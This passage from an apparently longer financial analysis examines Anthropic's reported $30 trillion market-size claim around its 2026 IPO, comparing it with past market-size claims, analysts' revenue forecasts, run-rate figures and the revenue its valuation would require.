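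He tested the idea on online advertising. In August 2015 he used each listed company's market value to calculate the revenue it would need in 2025 for investors to break even, given his assumptions about its profit margin, cost of capital and need for investment. Facebook would need $129 billion, and all the companies together would need $523 billion. Even on optimistic assumptions, he expected the whole online advertising market to reach only $466 billion, so he concluded that the companies as a group were overpriced.

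The market grew faster than he expected. Google, Amazon and Meta, Facebook's parent company, together sold about $480 billion of advertising in 2024, according to their annual reports, and Meta's revenue had already passed $129 billion in 2023. An investor who avoided Facebook in 2015 because of this test made an expensive mistake. The test depends on an estimate of the future market, which a sceptic can get wrong as easily as an enthusiast. Still, a few companies took most of the money. By 2019, Damodaran noted, the shares of Twitter and Snap had languished because investors doubted that they would ever make good profits.

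Cannabis fits the theory better. In October 2018, as Canada legalised the drug, the ten most valuable listed cannabis companies were worth more than $48 billion, over 20 times their combined revenue. Their defenders pointed to forecasts of a world market of $70 billion to $150 billion by 2024. Within about a year, cannabis shares had lost more than half their value, and Tilray, the most valuable of the companies, had lost 81%. Damodaran found no significant change in the businesses that would explain the fall.

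### What the argument implies for AI companies

SpaceX's $22.7 trillion market for enterprise applications and Anthropic's $30 trillion market for work add up to $52.7 trillion, close to the $60 trillion that all the world's workers earn. The two markets must overlap heavily, so both companies can be right about the size of their market, but they can't both capture all of it. OpenAI and Google are also competing for the same customers.

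The delusion is about prices, so the test needs the revenue that the prices require. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year for ten years, after which the company keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit and its shares trade at 25 times that profit. Ignoring dividends and new shares:

> revenue needed in ten years = price today × 1.1¹⁰ ÷ 25 ÷ 0.25

Each dollar of today's price then requires about 41 cents of annual revenue in ten years. Anthropic would need $830 billion at the $2 trillion valuation investors were discussing in August, and SpaceX would need about $730 billion at its IPO price. Whether the combined $1.56 trillion is too much depends on the market used for comparison.

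| Market | Yearly size | Share the two companies would need |
|---|---|---|
| Software, worldwide, 2026 | $1 trillion | 156% |
| Work done by AI, worldwide, 2030, middle scenario | $6 trillion | 26% |
| Work done by AI, worldwide, 2030, extreme scenario | $19 trillion | 8% |
| Anthropic's reported TAM | $30 trillion | 5% |

The two middle rows extend the scenarios of Anthropic's economists to the whole world, and the market would have another six years to grow after 2030. In the middle scenario, the 2026 prices are high but possible. SpaceX and Anthropic would need about a quarter of the money, leaving the rest for OpenAI, Google, the Chinese companies and everyone else. SpaceX could also earn part of its share from satellites.

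With a $30 trillion market, by contrast, almost any set of prices would pass the test. Twenty companies priced at $2 trillion each would together need only 55% of the market. The $30 trillion claim may be defensible as a count of the work AI could do, but it is too large to rule out any price that anyone was considering. Investors therefore have good reason not to use a company's own TAM to check whether its price makes sense.

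Adding the two companies' revenues also counts some money twice, because Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing out of its own revenue. The contradiction that Cornell and Damodaran describe arises only between companies that compete for the same sale, as the makers of Claude and Grok do.

### The internet shares of 1999

Nolan compares the AI companies with the internet companies of the late 1990s, which also asked investors to focus on a future market rather than their current finances. Nolan reports that the 199 internet stocks tracked by Mary Meeker of Morgan Stanley had a combined value of $450 billion in October 1999. The companies had combined sales of $21 billion and losses of $6.2 billion.

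Those companies were worth about 21 times their sales. At $2 trillion, Anthropic would be worth 31 times its July revenue run-rate, and SpaceX's IPO valued it at 95 times its 2025 revenue. Relative to sales, investors were paying more for AI in 2026 than for the internet in the autumn of 1999.

The AI businesses were in better condition than the internet companies, however. The internet companies lost about 30 cents for every dollar of sales. Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out some costs, of $559 million in the second quarter of 2026, or about 5 cents per dollar of sales, according to the documents that 金融界 cites. Alex Brunicki, the investor whom Nolan interviewed, said that many of the leading AI companies already had substantial revenue, while some internet companies went public based on their user numbers.

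The enthusiasts of 1999 were right that people would buy many things online. Yet more than two thirds of the online retailers that were listed in March 2000 failed, Damodaran writes, and Amazon's shares lost 90% of their value before the company recovered. Even an investor who was right about both the market and the winner could face heavy losses before the recovery.

In *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon*, an interview published by excessreturnspod, Damodaran rejected the idea that Amazon's success had been obvious in 1999. He thinks investors regret missing Amazon, and that fear of missing the next one leads them to pay $2 trillion for SpaceX. Brunicki expects the AI boom to produce both companies larger than any before them and many multibillion-dollar start-ups that "are going to go to zero".

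### Where precedents mislead

Only Uber's claim is old enough to compare with several years of revenue, and one case can't show whether large market-size claims are a good or a bad sign. Dina recalls that in 2019 the office-rental company WeWork cited a $3 trillion market for a share sale that it later abandoned. WeWork filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Uber claimed a market four times as large and prospered, but two cases are too few to show that larger claims are safer.

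People also remember these cases because they were extreme. Cornell and Damodaran chose their three markets to illustrate a thesis, so the examples show how the delusion works but not how often it happens. Measuring its frequency would take a sample of several hundred prospectuses, including unremarkable ones. A researcher would record each company's TAM and how it was calculated, then compare its revenue growth and share returns over the next five years with those of companies of similar age and industry that made smaller claims or none.

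Such a study would have to account for how differently professionals count the same market. After reading Uber's filing, the investment-research firm Morningstar estimated that Uber's total addressable market would be $650 billion by 2022 and might exceed $1 trillion in ten years. Goldman Sachs' *The Future of Mobility* (2019) put the market for mobility alone above $7 trillion. Goldman Sachs had helped to sell Uber's shares, which is a reason to trust its figure less. But the two estimates also measure different things, since one covers what Uber might plausibly compete for and the other covers nearly all spending on getting around. Uber's later revenue is well below both estimates, so it doesn't show which was better. Comparing Anthropic's $30 trillion with Uber's $12.3 trillion, or with the newspapers' $6 trillion, has the same weakness.

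Precedents can also make a reader too sceptical, because some markets that seem fanciful do develop. SpaceX began selling satellite internet in 2020. Five years later, its connectivity business had $11.4 billion in revenue, growing at 50% a year, and an operating profit of $4.4 billion. Uber's record may also be a poor guide to Anthropic. Uber had to recruit drivers and satisfy regulators city by city, and in 2019 it still couldn't operate freely in Germany, Japan or Spain. Anthropic can sell a new model to customers in many countries on the day it is released, if it has enough computing capacity, and its growth in the first half of 2026 far exceeded anything in Uber's history.

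## How to weigh what analysts and investors said about it

Many reactions to Anthropic's $30 trillion figure addressed different questions. Some people disputed the arithmetic. Others asked whether anyone meant the number as a forecast, or worried that it would mislead small investors. These questions are separate because the figure can be calculated correctly, have no value as a forecast, and still lead some buyers to overpay.

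Much of the reaction was mockery. A post joking that "they're selling a country" spread within a day. Dina's article in The Next Web described Anthropic as selling SpaceX's AI story "without the rockets attached". *Anthropic IPO to pitch $30tn AI market to investors*, from the broker Saxo, recalled SpaceX's claim to the largest market in human history and added that "it seems Anthropic sees more". The jokes show that the number surprised people, but they don't show whether it was wrong.

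### Whether the arithmetic is sound

Nolan reports that Fred Hickey, who edits the investment newsletter The High-Tech Strategist, wrote on X of the "absurdity" of the claim. He based this on a comparison with US GDP, which can't settle the matter because GDP doesn't measure sales. He has also been bearish about technology shares for years and sells his newsletter to people who want such warnings, so he would probably have objected to a much smaller figure too.

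In *Portents Of Doom*, the blogger DSHR (2026) had already compared SpaceX's claim with US GDP in July, but the post's argument about Anthropic and OpenAI is more useful. DSHR argued that AI companies had inflated demand with subsidies they could no longer afford. If customers would buy much less at a price that covers costs, current sales overstate the size of the market. Anthropic's results that summer are evidence against this, at least for Anthropic, because its revenue kept growing and it made an adjusted operating profit in the second quarter.

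Aswath Damodaran, the New York University professor who co-wrote *The Big Market Delusion*, is the best-qualified critic, but the remark that reporters attached to the story was about SpaceX. He told the Journal that a $26.5 trillion estimate of the AI market was "reaching the end of what's plausible and pushing beyond". According to The Next Web, the estimate was SpaceX's, and he was speaking before the company's IPO in June. Anthropic's figure was larger and apparently used similar reasoning, so he would probably have said the same of it, though he had not seen Anthropic's calculation.

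He was blunter in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, a set of NYU Stern slides from August 2026. He called a $22 trillion market for SpaceX's AI business "more hallucination than estimate", and described the total addressable market (TAM) as a "gaming tool" that founders, venture capitalists and bankers use. But in a June interview that excessreturnspod published as *Full Transcript*, he had said that even people less optimistic than SpaceX would arrive at "a really big business".

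In his slides, Damodaran calculated how much revenue investors were already counting on rather than estimating a TAM himself. He put the combined value of companies selling AI products and services at $5 trillion, which he thought was probably too low. If the companies kept 20% of their revenue as operating profit, they would need about $5 trillion in annual revenue within ten years for investors to break even, or more than $8 trillion if it took fifteen. Even the larger amount is less than a third of Anthropic's $30 trillion figure.

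Damodaran has less to gain from the answer than someone who sells shares or market warnings. But he has argued against stories about big markets since at least 2019, so he would be slow to accept one.

Most people who defended the reasoning supported a more modest claim than $30 trillion. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that "you could argue" for counting programmers' pay as Claude's market. His reasoning extends to other people's pay only where AI can do their work from start to finish. In May, Trefis extended the argument to lawyers, analysts, engineers, consultants and support staff, but described the resulting market only as "multi-trillion-dollar".

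A hedge fund manager named Sacerdote estimated the market for coding alone at about $500 billion a year. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) notes that he supplied both inputs himself, so the estimate is only as reliable as his guesses. In February, ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s white-collar doomsaying perfect pre-IPO theatre* set out two possible markets, AI software and the whole professional services industry, using estimates from the research firms Gartner and The Business Research Company.

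| Market | Yearly size | Source of the estimate | How many times larger $30 trillion is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | $0.5 trillion | Sacerdote | 60 |
| AI software, 2027 | $0.64 trillion | Gartner | 47 |
| AI revenue that investors needed within ten years | $5 trillion | Damodaran | 6 |
| Professional services worldwide, 2027 | $7.4 trillion | The Business Research Company | 4 |

The professional services estimate is closest to what Brunicki and Trefis had in mind, but it is only a quarter of the reported figure. Much of the difference could be work that companies do for themselves. A manufacturer's accountants and sales staff don't belong to the professional services industry, but Claude might do some of their work too. It is reasonable to include these workers, as long as the estimate shows how many there are and how much of their work AI can do.

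One customer's decision is some of the best evidence against counting all this work as Anthropic's market. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and news information, built its own AI model on Qwen, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba gives away. Anthropic may therefore not be paid for the work that the new model does. Joel Hron, Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, compared the choice to "renting a house versus buying a house". The programme cost about $40 million over two years, according to Vested Finance, and the final training run reportedly cost only $450,000.

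Thomson Reuters still used Claude for most of the work in its legal assistant, CoCounsel. Few companies have $40 million and a large archive of legal texts to train on. But ION Analytics argued in September that if many customers found cheaper models good enough, the remaining premium market would probably be too small to support even Anthropic's forecast of $200 billion in revenue for 2028.

Outsiders can judge Anthropic's method, but to judge the $30 trillion total they would need a table showing, for each occupation and country, the wages, the share of the work that AI can do, and the price Anthropic expects to charge. Anthropic could resolve most of this dispute by publishing one.

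### Whether anyone meant it as a forecast

Brunicki expected professional investors to treat the figure as a kind of mission statement. He told Nolan they would build their own models of Anthropic's cash flow over about the next five years, starting from its current markets, contracts and planned products. Dina similarly reads the $30 trillion as a statement that Anthropic thinks its business is doing work, not just selling software.

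The bankers' reported plans for valuing the company support this reading. They were using the 2028 revenue forecast and the prices of comparable companies, according to the Reuters report that Euronext carried. SpaceX and Cloudflare both traded at 41.6 times their expected 2026 revenue. At that multiple, a company expected to take in $48 billion in 2026 is worth about $2 trillion, and the calculation doesn't require an estimate of its market size.

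Investors waiting for the prospectus also had other things to check. Fortune pointed to Anthropic's business customers, whose spending is more predictable than individual subscriptions. Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital told the magazine that he would look second at the supply of computing capacity. His fund owns part of OpenAI, which is a reason to discount his opinion of Anthropic, but computing capacity is worth checking regardless.

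Damodaran's valuation shows that an investor can reject a huge market-size estimate and still pay a very high price for the company. 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) reports that he valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion on 28 October, two days after the S-1 became public. He expected revenue of about $1 trillion a year by 2036, with a best case of $1.5 trillion and a worst case of $200 billion. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) expected both bulls and bears to call him hopelessly wrong.

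The result is consistent with his August slides, where he calculated that a $2 trillion price would require nearly $1.2 trillion of revenue in ten years. He assumed a 30% operating margin after tax and a 10% yearly return. His revenue figure is higher than the $830 billion in the previous section's example mainly because it implies a share price of about 14 times profit at that point, rather than 25.

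In his valuation, Anthropic's value still depends on how big the market for AI becomes and how much of it the company wins. Revenue of $1 trillion is about 3% of a $30 trillion market or 20% of a $5 trillion market. The valuation is the same in both cases if costs are the same, but the 20% share would be harder to win against OpenAI, Google and free models. A larger market estimate therefore makes the same revenue forecast look easier to achieve.

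An estimate of the total addressable market (TAM) can affect the share price even if nobody mistakes it for a forecast. Juby Babu of Reuters, cited by The Next Web, noted that companies use it to support their case for growth when they list, to choose products, and to frame their rivalry with other companies. It also helps to justify spending. Anthropic had reportedly promised about $330 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft over periods of up to ten years, by Vested Finance's count, and such contracts make sense only if sales grow far beyond their 2026 level.

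An analyst can test how much a valuation depends on the $30 trillion market size by replacing it with $10 trillion in the spreadsheet. If the estimated price falls, the analyst has been using the market size as part of a forecast, however the prospectus describes it. Otherwise, the valuation doesn't depend on the claim.

### Whether it misleads small investors

Hickey and Brunicki both thought that small investors were at risk. Hickey alleged a motive, writing that such claims let Wall Street and Silicon Valley take as much money as possible from "unwitting 'investors'" before the bubble collapses. His comparison with GDP is not evidence of that motive. Brunicki predicted only that people who don't build their own spreadsheets would be more likely to take a "headline‑grabbing" number at face value.

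Brunicki's warning carries more weight partly because he is a venture capitalist. Venture capitalists profit when the public pays high prices for young technology companies, so he had little reason to discourage buyers. His prediction that many AI start-ups would fail also went against that interest.

Vested Finance explains how the number might mislead even someone who knows what a TAM is. The same forecast can be described as requiring revenue to grow tenfold in two years or as winning two thirds of one percent of an enormous market. An investor who hears the first description will question the assumptions, but may accept the second without much thought.

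This is a plausible account of how people think, but the article's numbers are careless. It describes growth from the July run-rate of $65 billion to $200 billion as tenfold, when it is about threefold. It also compares Anthropic's forecast share of its market with supposed forecasts of 0.19% for Uber and 0.07% for SpaceX, but those percentages match the companies' past revenue. Vested sells small investors access to American shares and told readers it expected to offer Anthropic's, so it too was warning against its own interest.

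The risk was larger than in an IPO sold only to institutions, because Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The sale was bigger than SpaceX's, which raised at least $75 billion, so small investors could have bought more than $15 billion of the stock.

People who received those shares did better at first than people who had to buy them on the market. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the offer price was $83 and trading opened at $111.50. The opening price briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, about a third above Damodaran's estimate, while the offer price was close to it. A small investor who accepted his valuation could have justified buying at the offer price but not at the opening price.

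ION Analytics suggested in February that demand from small investors might produce a large jump after the IPO. The jump came, but it doesn't show who was buying or why. Professional investors could also buy at the open, and many may have received fewer shares in the IPO than they wanted.

Research on small investors gives Brunicki's warning some indirect support. In *All That Glitters* (2008), the economists Brad Barber and Terrance Odean compared the trades of individual investors with those of professional money managers. Individuals were net buyers of shares that attracted attention, such as those in the news or those whose price had just moved sharply. The economists attribute this to people having thousands of shares to choose from and considering mainly the ones they have noticed. Barber, Odean and two colleagues later found that the shares bought most heavily by customers of the trading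 app Robinhood did about 5% worse than expected over the next 20 trading days.

Both studies concern attention rather than market-size claims. Anthropic would have been front-page news without the $30 trillion figure, so the figure may have added little attention. A direct test would randomly assign small investors to read one of two company summaries, identical except that only one includes the figure, and ask what they would pay for a share. A difference between the groups would show that the figure affects what investors are willing to pay, but whether it misleads them would also depend on how well the summary explained what it means.

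People who bought SpaceX shares at the offer price of about $135 had lost more than a fifth of their money by early August, when the shares hit a low below $105. By the end of the month the price had recovered to about where it started, according to The Next Web. The fall is a warning to investors, but it isn't evidence about the effect of SpaceX's total addressable market, because shares often move that much for reasons unrelated to market size.

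Hickey's complaint that regulators allow such claims to continue is too sweeping. In September 2024 the SEC fined the biotechnology company Zymergen $30 million for misleading investors in its IPO, Vested Finance reports. Part of the case concerned a market estimate of only $1 billion a year, which the SEC said relied on unreasonable assumptions. A company can therefore be penalized for a small market estimate, and a very large one may be lawful if its assumptions are reasonable and the prospectus explains them. But the fine came too late to protect Zymergen's investors, who had bought about $530 million of shares in April 2021. The company went bankrupt in 2023, the year before the fine.

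## How to set the figure against forecasts of Anthropic's revenue

In 2026, Anthropic forecast its revenue to raise money, and its bankers used the forecast to work out a share price. Outside analysts made their own forecasts to judge whether that price was reasonable. None of the published forecasts exceeds about 5% of $30 trillion.

### Anthropic's forecast for 2028

Anthropic's own forecast mattered most for the share price. The company expected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. Reuters reported the forecast on 15 August, and *Anthropic Expects Mind-Blowing $200 Billion Revenue in 2028 as IPO Looms* (Duprey, 2026) attributes the range to two people familiar with the company's finances. At $2 trillion, Anthropic would be worth about 10 times its forecast revenue for 2028.

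Duprey calls it unusual to price shares on a forecast for 2028, because investors normally use the past year's results or, at most, next year's estimate. But other AI companies had done it that year. The chip company Cerebras used a forecast for 2028 before its IPO, and SpaceX's forecasts ran to 2029, according to 金融界. A distant forecast suits the seller of a fast-growing company because the price is a smaller multiple of later revenue. The same $2 trillion is about 30 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

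Anthropic's forecast of close to $200 billion in revenue is for 2028, as Reuters originally reported and 金融界 repeated on 26 August. Fortune (2026) wrote the same day that Anthropic expected this by the end of the decade, which sounds like 2030. Anthropic would have to grow by about 78% a year from its third-quarter level to take in $200 billion in 2028, but only 32% a year to do so in 2030.

Anthropic's earlier revenue forecasts were much too low, although a company about to sell shares has a reason to forecast high. In the summer of 2025, its most optimistic projection for 2028 was $70 billion (Muppidi, *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow*). By the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was running at $68 billion a year. Early in 2026, it expected up to $18 billion for that year and $55 billion for 2027 (Muppidi, *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%*),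 but it took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

This record makes the $200 billion forecast more believable than it would be from a company that had missed its targets, but the whole record comes from one boom. Anthropic also nearly tripled its forecast for 2028 within about a year, which suggests that it can't predict revenue two years ahead very accurately.

### What outside analysts expected

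In *Anthropic*, a note for the data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) set out three scenarios for 2030. They differ mainly in gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Rolfes expected revenue of $150 billion to $200 billion with a margin below 35%, $250 billion to $350 billion with a margin of 40% to 50%, and $400 billion to $500 billion with a margin above 55%.

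He asked whether Anthropic was worth the $965 billion that private investors had just agreed on. He assumed that shareholders want a 12% annual return and that growth eventually settles at 3%. To justify that price, the company would need $120 billion to $135 billion of spare cash in 2030, after all its costs and investments. If it keeps 30% to 35% of its revenue as cash, it would need $345 billion to $450 billion in revenue, which is at or above the top of his middle scenario. By August, investors were discussing a price twice as high.

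The venture investor Tunguz asked how long Anthropic would take to reach $200 billion a year in revenue, which he thought would make it more valuable than the chip company Nvidia. He estimated three years if it kept growing fast, four if growth slowed steadily and seven if it slowed quickly. The growth rates he lists give those results if revenue starts at about $30 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's run-rate in April. Starting from July's $65 billion, the same rates reach $200 billion in two years in the first two cases and four years in the third.

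The newsletter rootcapital worked from costs instead. In *'Overstretched' valuations, and Anthropic growing 50% in a few weeks*, it estimated in May that Anthropic would spend $60 billion to $70 billion a year on computing by 2028 under its contracts. For computing to take only 30% of revenue, revenue would have to be $200 billion to $230 billion. This is an estimate of what Anthropic needs to sell, and customers may buy less.

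The result also depends heavily on the 30%, which comes from an outside estimate of the cost of running the models for customers. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent the equivalent of 58% of its revenue on all computing and infrastructure, including training new models. At 58%, the same spending would imply revenue of only $100 billion to $120 billion.

At the optimistic end, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells detailed models of AI companies' finances, expected Anthropic to become the first $6 trillion company "as a base-case possibility" in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*. If a mature technology company trades at about 21 times its profit and keeps 24% of its revenue as profit, a $6 trillion valuation requires about $1.2 trillion in annual revenue. The profit in their title appeared only on Anthropic's adjusted measure, which excludes share-based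 pay and charitable gifts. Anthropic made about $2.5 billion in the third quarter on that measure, but had an operating loss of $567 million once those costs were included.

| Forecast | Year | Revenue | Share of $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer 2025 (most optimistic) | 2028 | $70 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | 2027 | $55 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 2028 | $190–200 billion | 0.6–0.7% |
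| rootcapital, May 2026 | 2028 | $200–230 billion | 0.7–0.8% |
| Rolfes, June 2026, low | 2030 | $150–200 billion | 0.5–0.7% |
| Rolfes, June 2026, middle | 2030 | $250–350 billion | 0.8–1.2% |
| Rolfes, June 2026, high | 2030 | $400–500 billion | 1.3–1.7% |
| Damodaran, October 2026 | 2036 | $1 trillion | 3.3% |

Rolfes, Tunguz and rootcapital worked from margins, growth rates and contracts, so they didn't need to know the size of the market. Actual spending gives a better sense of scale than the $30 trillion figure. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in 2026. Anthropic therefore expects to sell about as much in 2028 as the entire industry sold in 2026.

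### What run-rate revenue hides

Anthropic's run-rate revenue made these forecasts look plausible. It rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion in July, and *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates $80 billion for the end of October.

The prospectus allows a check against Anthropic's recorded revenue. The company filed an amended version on 2 November that includes the third quarter, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes it in detail. The figure below for the last quarter of 2025 is the year's total minus the first nine months.

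| Quarter | Recorded revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Revenue times four | Run-rate near that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | 76% | $5.5 billion | |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | $8.2 billion | $9 billion (end of December) |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | $18.9 billion | $30 billion (early April) |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $46.2 billion | $47 billion (May) |
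| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $67.8 billion | $65 billion (end of July) |

Where the dates match, the last two columns agree well, so nothing here suggests that Anthropic inflated its run-rate. But it is a mistake to treat the run-rate as a year's revenue. It was $9 billion at the end of 2025, but Anthropic took in only $4.6 billion that year. In June, Rolfes warned investors about this and forecast recorded revenue of $35 billion to $44 billion for 2026. His forecast was too low, since revenue will pass $50 billion even if the fourth quarter only matches the third.

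Annualised growth rates mislead even more. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, is wrong because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was describing an annualised rate. Revenue that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year. Anthropic's run-rate had roughly tripled since the end of December, and its recorded revenue in the first quarter was 2.3 times that of the quarter before.

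A run-rate also doesn't show whether customers have promised to keep paying. Before the filing, Rolfes told Morningstar (*How Anthropic makes money*) that outsiders didn't know how many people were consistently paying the same amount. This matters because Anthropic gets 79% of its revenue from usage, which customers can cut at any time. At the end of September, it had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future sales, about two months' worth at October's estimated run-rate.

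So far customers have increased their spending rather than cut it. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were now paying about nine times as much. Rolfes had guessed 140%, with an upper limit of 170%. This shows strong demand, but it also means that most of the growth came from existing customers using more, and no customer can multiply its spending by nine every year.

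Anthropic doesn't keep all the revenue it reports. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company's marketplace, Anthropic records the whole payment as revenue and the marketplace's fee as an expense. Anthropic also estimated that customers who broke its rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion. It would lose such revenue if it fully enforced the rules.

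### What the third quarter did to the forecasts

On 14 October, Anthropic told investors that third-quarter revenue had reached $16.8 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). The amended filing gives $16.956 billion. Revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier, but quarter-on-quarter growth had fallen from 144% to 47%.

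The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* reports that some people left the October meeting expecting the company to hold down its price. Reuters heard that attendees had discussed a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, well below August's figure of $2 trillion.

Yet the forecast for 2028 remained easily achievable despite the slowdown. In the third quarter Anthropic added $5.4 billion to its quarterly revenue. If it adds the same amount every quarter, its revenue in 2028 will be $230 billion, even though its quarterly growth rate would fall from 32% in the next quarter to 9% by the end of 2028. To reach $200 billion, it needs to add only about $4.4 billion a quarter.

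The slowdown lowered the price more because a price of $2 trillion depends mostly on what happens after 2028. A company that reaches $200 billion in revenue while doubling every year is worth far more than one that gets there by adding about the same amount each year.

Part of the slowdown came from Anthropic's price cuts. Contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). With the same usage but no cuts, growth would have been 52% instead of 47%. The cuts may have increased usage, so even this small correction is probably too large.

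A shortage of computing capacity is a more important possible cause. The forecasting company FutureSearch argues that Anthropic has had more demand than it could serve, and expects Anthropic's capacity to roughly double by early 2027. The third-quarter accounts support the idea of a shortage. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity that, by its own account, cost "significantly more" than its long-term contracts, which it would have had no reason to do if it had idle machines. But it may have needed some of that capacity to train models, which would make the spending weaker evidence of unmet customer demand.

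In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thought revenue growth was likely to pick up in the fourth quarter, but FutureSearch notes that the prospectus expects growth to slow further as the company gets bigger. Sacra's estimates fit the prospectus better. To grow by 47% again, Anthropic would need about $25 billion in fourth-quarter revenue, an average rate of $100 billion a year, whereas Sacra estimated the rate at $80 billion at the end of October.

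But the growth rate had slowed before, to 48% in the last quarter of 2025, and then almost tripled. A forecast that extended that slowdown into 2026 would have been far too low.

### How much revenue the price requires

In August, Damodaran had calculated how much revenue a $2 trillion price would require. The economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) did the same in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* on 30 October, four days after Anthropic's prospectus was published. They concluded that the company would need $519 billion in revenue by 2031. Jared Bernstein was President Biden's chief economic adviser, and he and Ryan Cummings had already argued that AI investment looked like a bubble.

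A footnote gives their assumptions, so a reader can repeat the calculation for a $2 trillion price:

1. Investors want a return of 10% a year for five years, so the company has to be worth $2 trillion × 1.1⁵, or $3.22 trillion, in 2031.
2. By then its shares trade at 21.3 times yearly earnings, like those of the technology companies in the S&P 500 index. Earnings therefore have to be $3.22 trillion ÷ 21.3, or $151 billion.
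3. Before tax the company keeps 30% of its revenue. After tax at 21% it keeps 30% × 0.79, or 23.7%.
4. Revenue has to be $151 billion ÷ 0.237, or $638 billion.

The result is $119 billion more than the $519 billion Bernstein and Cummings published. Their figure corresponds to a price of about $1.63 trillion, which is within the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion range they give for the IPO, but the rest of their post is about a $2 trillion company. They also say that revenue of $251 billion would be half of what the valuation implies, which suggests a total of $502 billion, not $519 billion. The post doesn't explain either difference.

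The error, if it is one, weakens their own argument. Their figure of $519 billion is $80 billion more than Google's current revenue, while the corrected figure is about $200 billion more. At a price of $1.5 trillion, the same method gives $479 billion, still more than Google's revenue. In November, Anthropic set a price range that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*), which would require about $450 billion in revenue.

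Bernstein and Cummings call their assumptions conservative, meaning that they make the target easier to reach. Their assumed profit margin does make it easier. Half of the technology companies in the index have an operating margin below 23.9%, and Anthropic's adjusted margin in the third quarter was 15%. The table shows the revenue needed in 2031 when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption changed | Price of $2 trillion | Price of $1.5 trillion |
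|---|---|---|
| None | $638 billion | $479 billion |
| Operating margin of 23.9% | $801 billion | $601 billion |
| Operating margin of 15% | $1,276 billion | $957 billion |
| Shares trade at 30 times earnings | $453 billion | $340 billion |
| Investors accept 8% a year | $582 billion | $437 billion |

The assumed price-to-earnings ratio may be too low. Investors pay more for a dollar of profit when they expect profit to grow quickly, and a company that has just multiplied its revenue by nine in five years might well trade at an above-average ratio. On the other hand, the method assumes that Anthropic issues no new shares. If it increased its share count by 2% a year to pay its staff, it would need $704 billion in revenue to give investors who bought at a $2 trillion valuation a 10% annual return.

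PitchBook's method is more demanding. Scaling Rolfes's estimate from a valuation of $965 billion to one of $2 trillion gives $715 billion to $930 billion, which Anthropic would need in 2030, a year earlier. Most of the difference arises because Rolfes thinks shareholders should want a 12% return from such a risky company, while Bernstein and Cummings use 10%.

If Anthropic takes in $200 billion in 2028, as it forecasts, its revenue would then have to grow by 47% a year for three more years to justify a valuation of $2 trillion under Bernstein and Cummings's assumptions. A valuation of $1.5 trillion would require growth of 34% a year over the same period. An investor can therefore believe Anthropic's forecast and still think the shares are too expensive at $2 trillion.

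An investor cannot use the method to determine whether Anthropic will succeed. The required $638 billion is only 2.1% of a $30 trillion market, but it is more than three times what the whole generative AI industry was earning in 2026.

Bernstein and Cummings add that if Anthropic reached only half the required revenue, its valuation would halve and investors would lose $1 trillion. This assumes the same margin and the same multiple of earnings. A company that fell so far short would probably trade at a lower multiple too, so the loss could be larger.

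### Two versions of the next year

In the investment newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) examined how much the prospectus reveals about the starting point for such calculations. The first version of the filing gave third-quarter revenue only as 86 times the $197 million of late 2024, so Cape Fear worked from about $16.9 billion. It concluded that revenue over the next year could be about $82 billion or $193 billion, depending on how one interprets the third quarter.

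Simple arithmetic reproduces both numbers. If revenue keeps growing at 47% a quarter for four more quarters, it will total $193 billion over those quarters. The low figure results if the growth rate keeps falling to about a third of its previous level each quarter, as it did in the third quarter. Growth would then be 15% in the next quarter, 5% in the one after, and less than 1% by the summer of 2027, for a four-quarter total of about $82 billion.

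Neither figure is a likely forecast. The high figure assumes that Anthropic's growth, which is slowing rapidly, will stop slowing, and Sacra's estimate for October already makes that doubtful. The low figure assumes that growth will almost end within a year, although Sacra's estimate is close to the first step in that projection. Adding $5.4 billion every quarter, as in the third quarter, gives $122 billion. Cape Fear Advisors says that it constructed the low case itself and that every growth rate it measured in the filing gives $193 billion or more.

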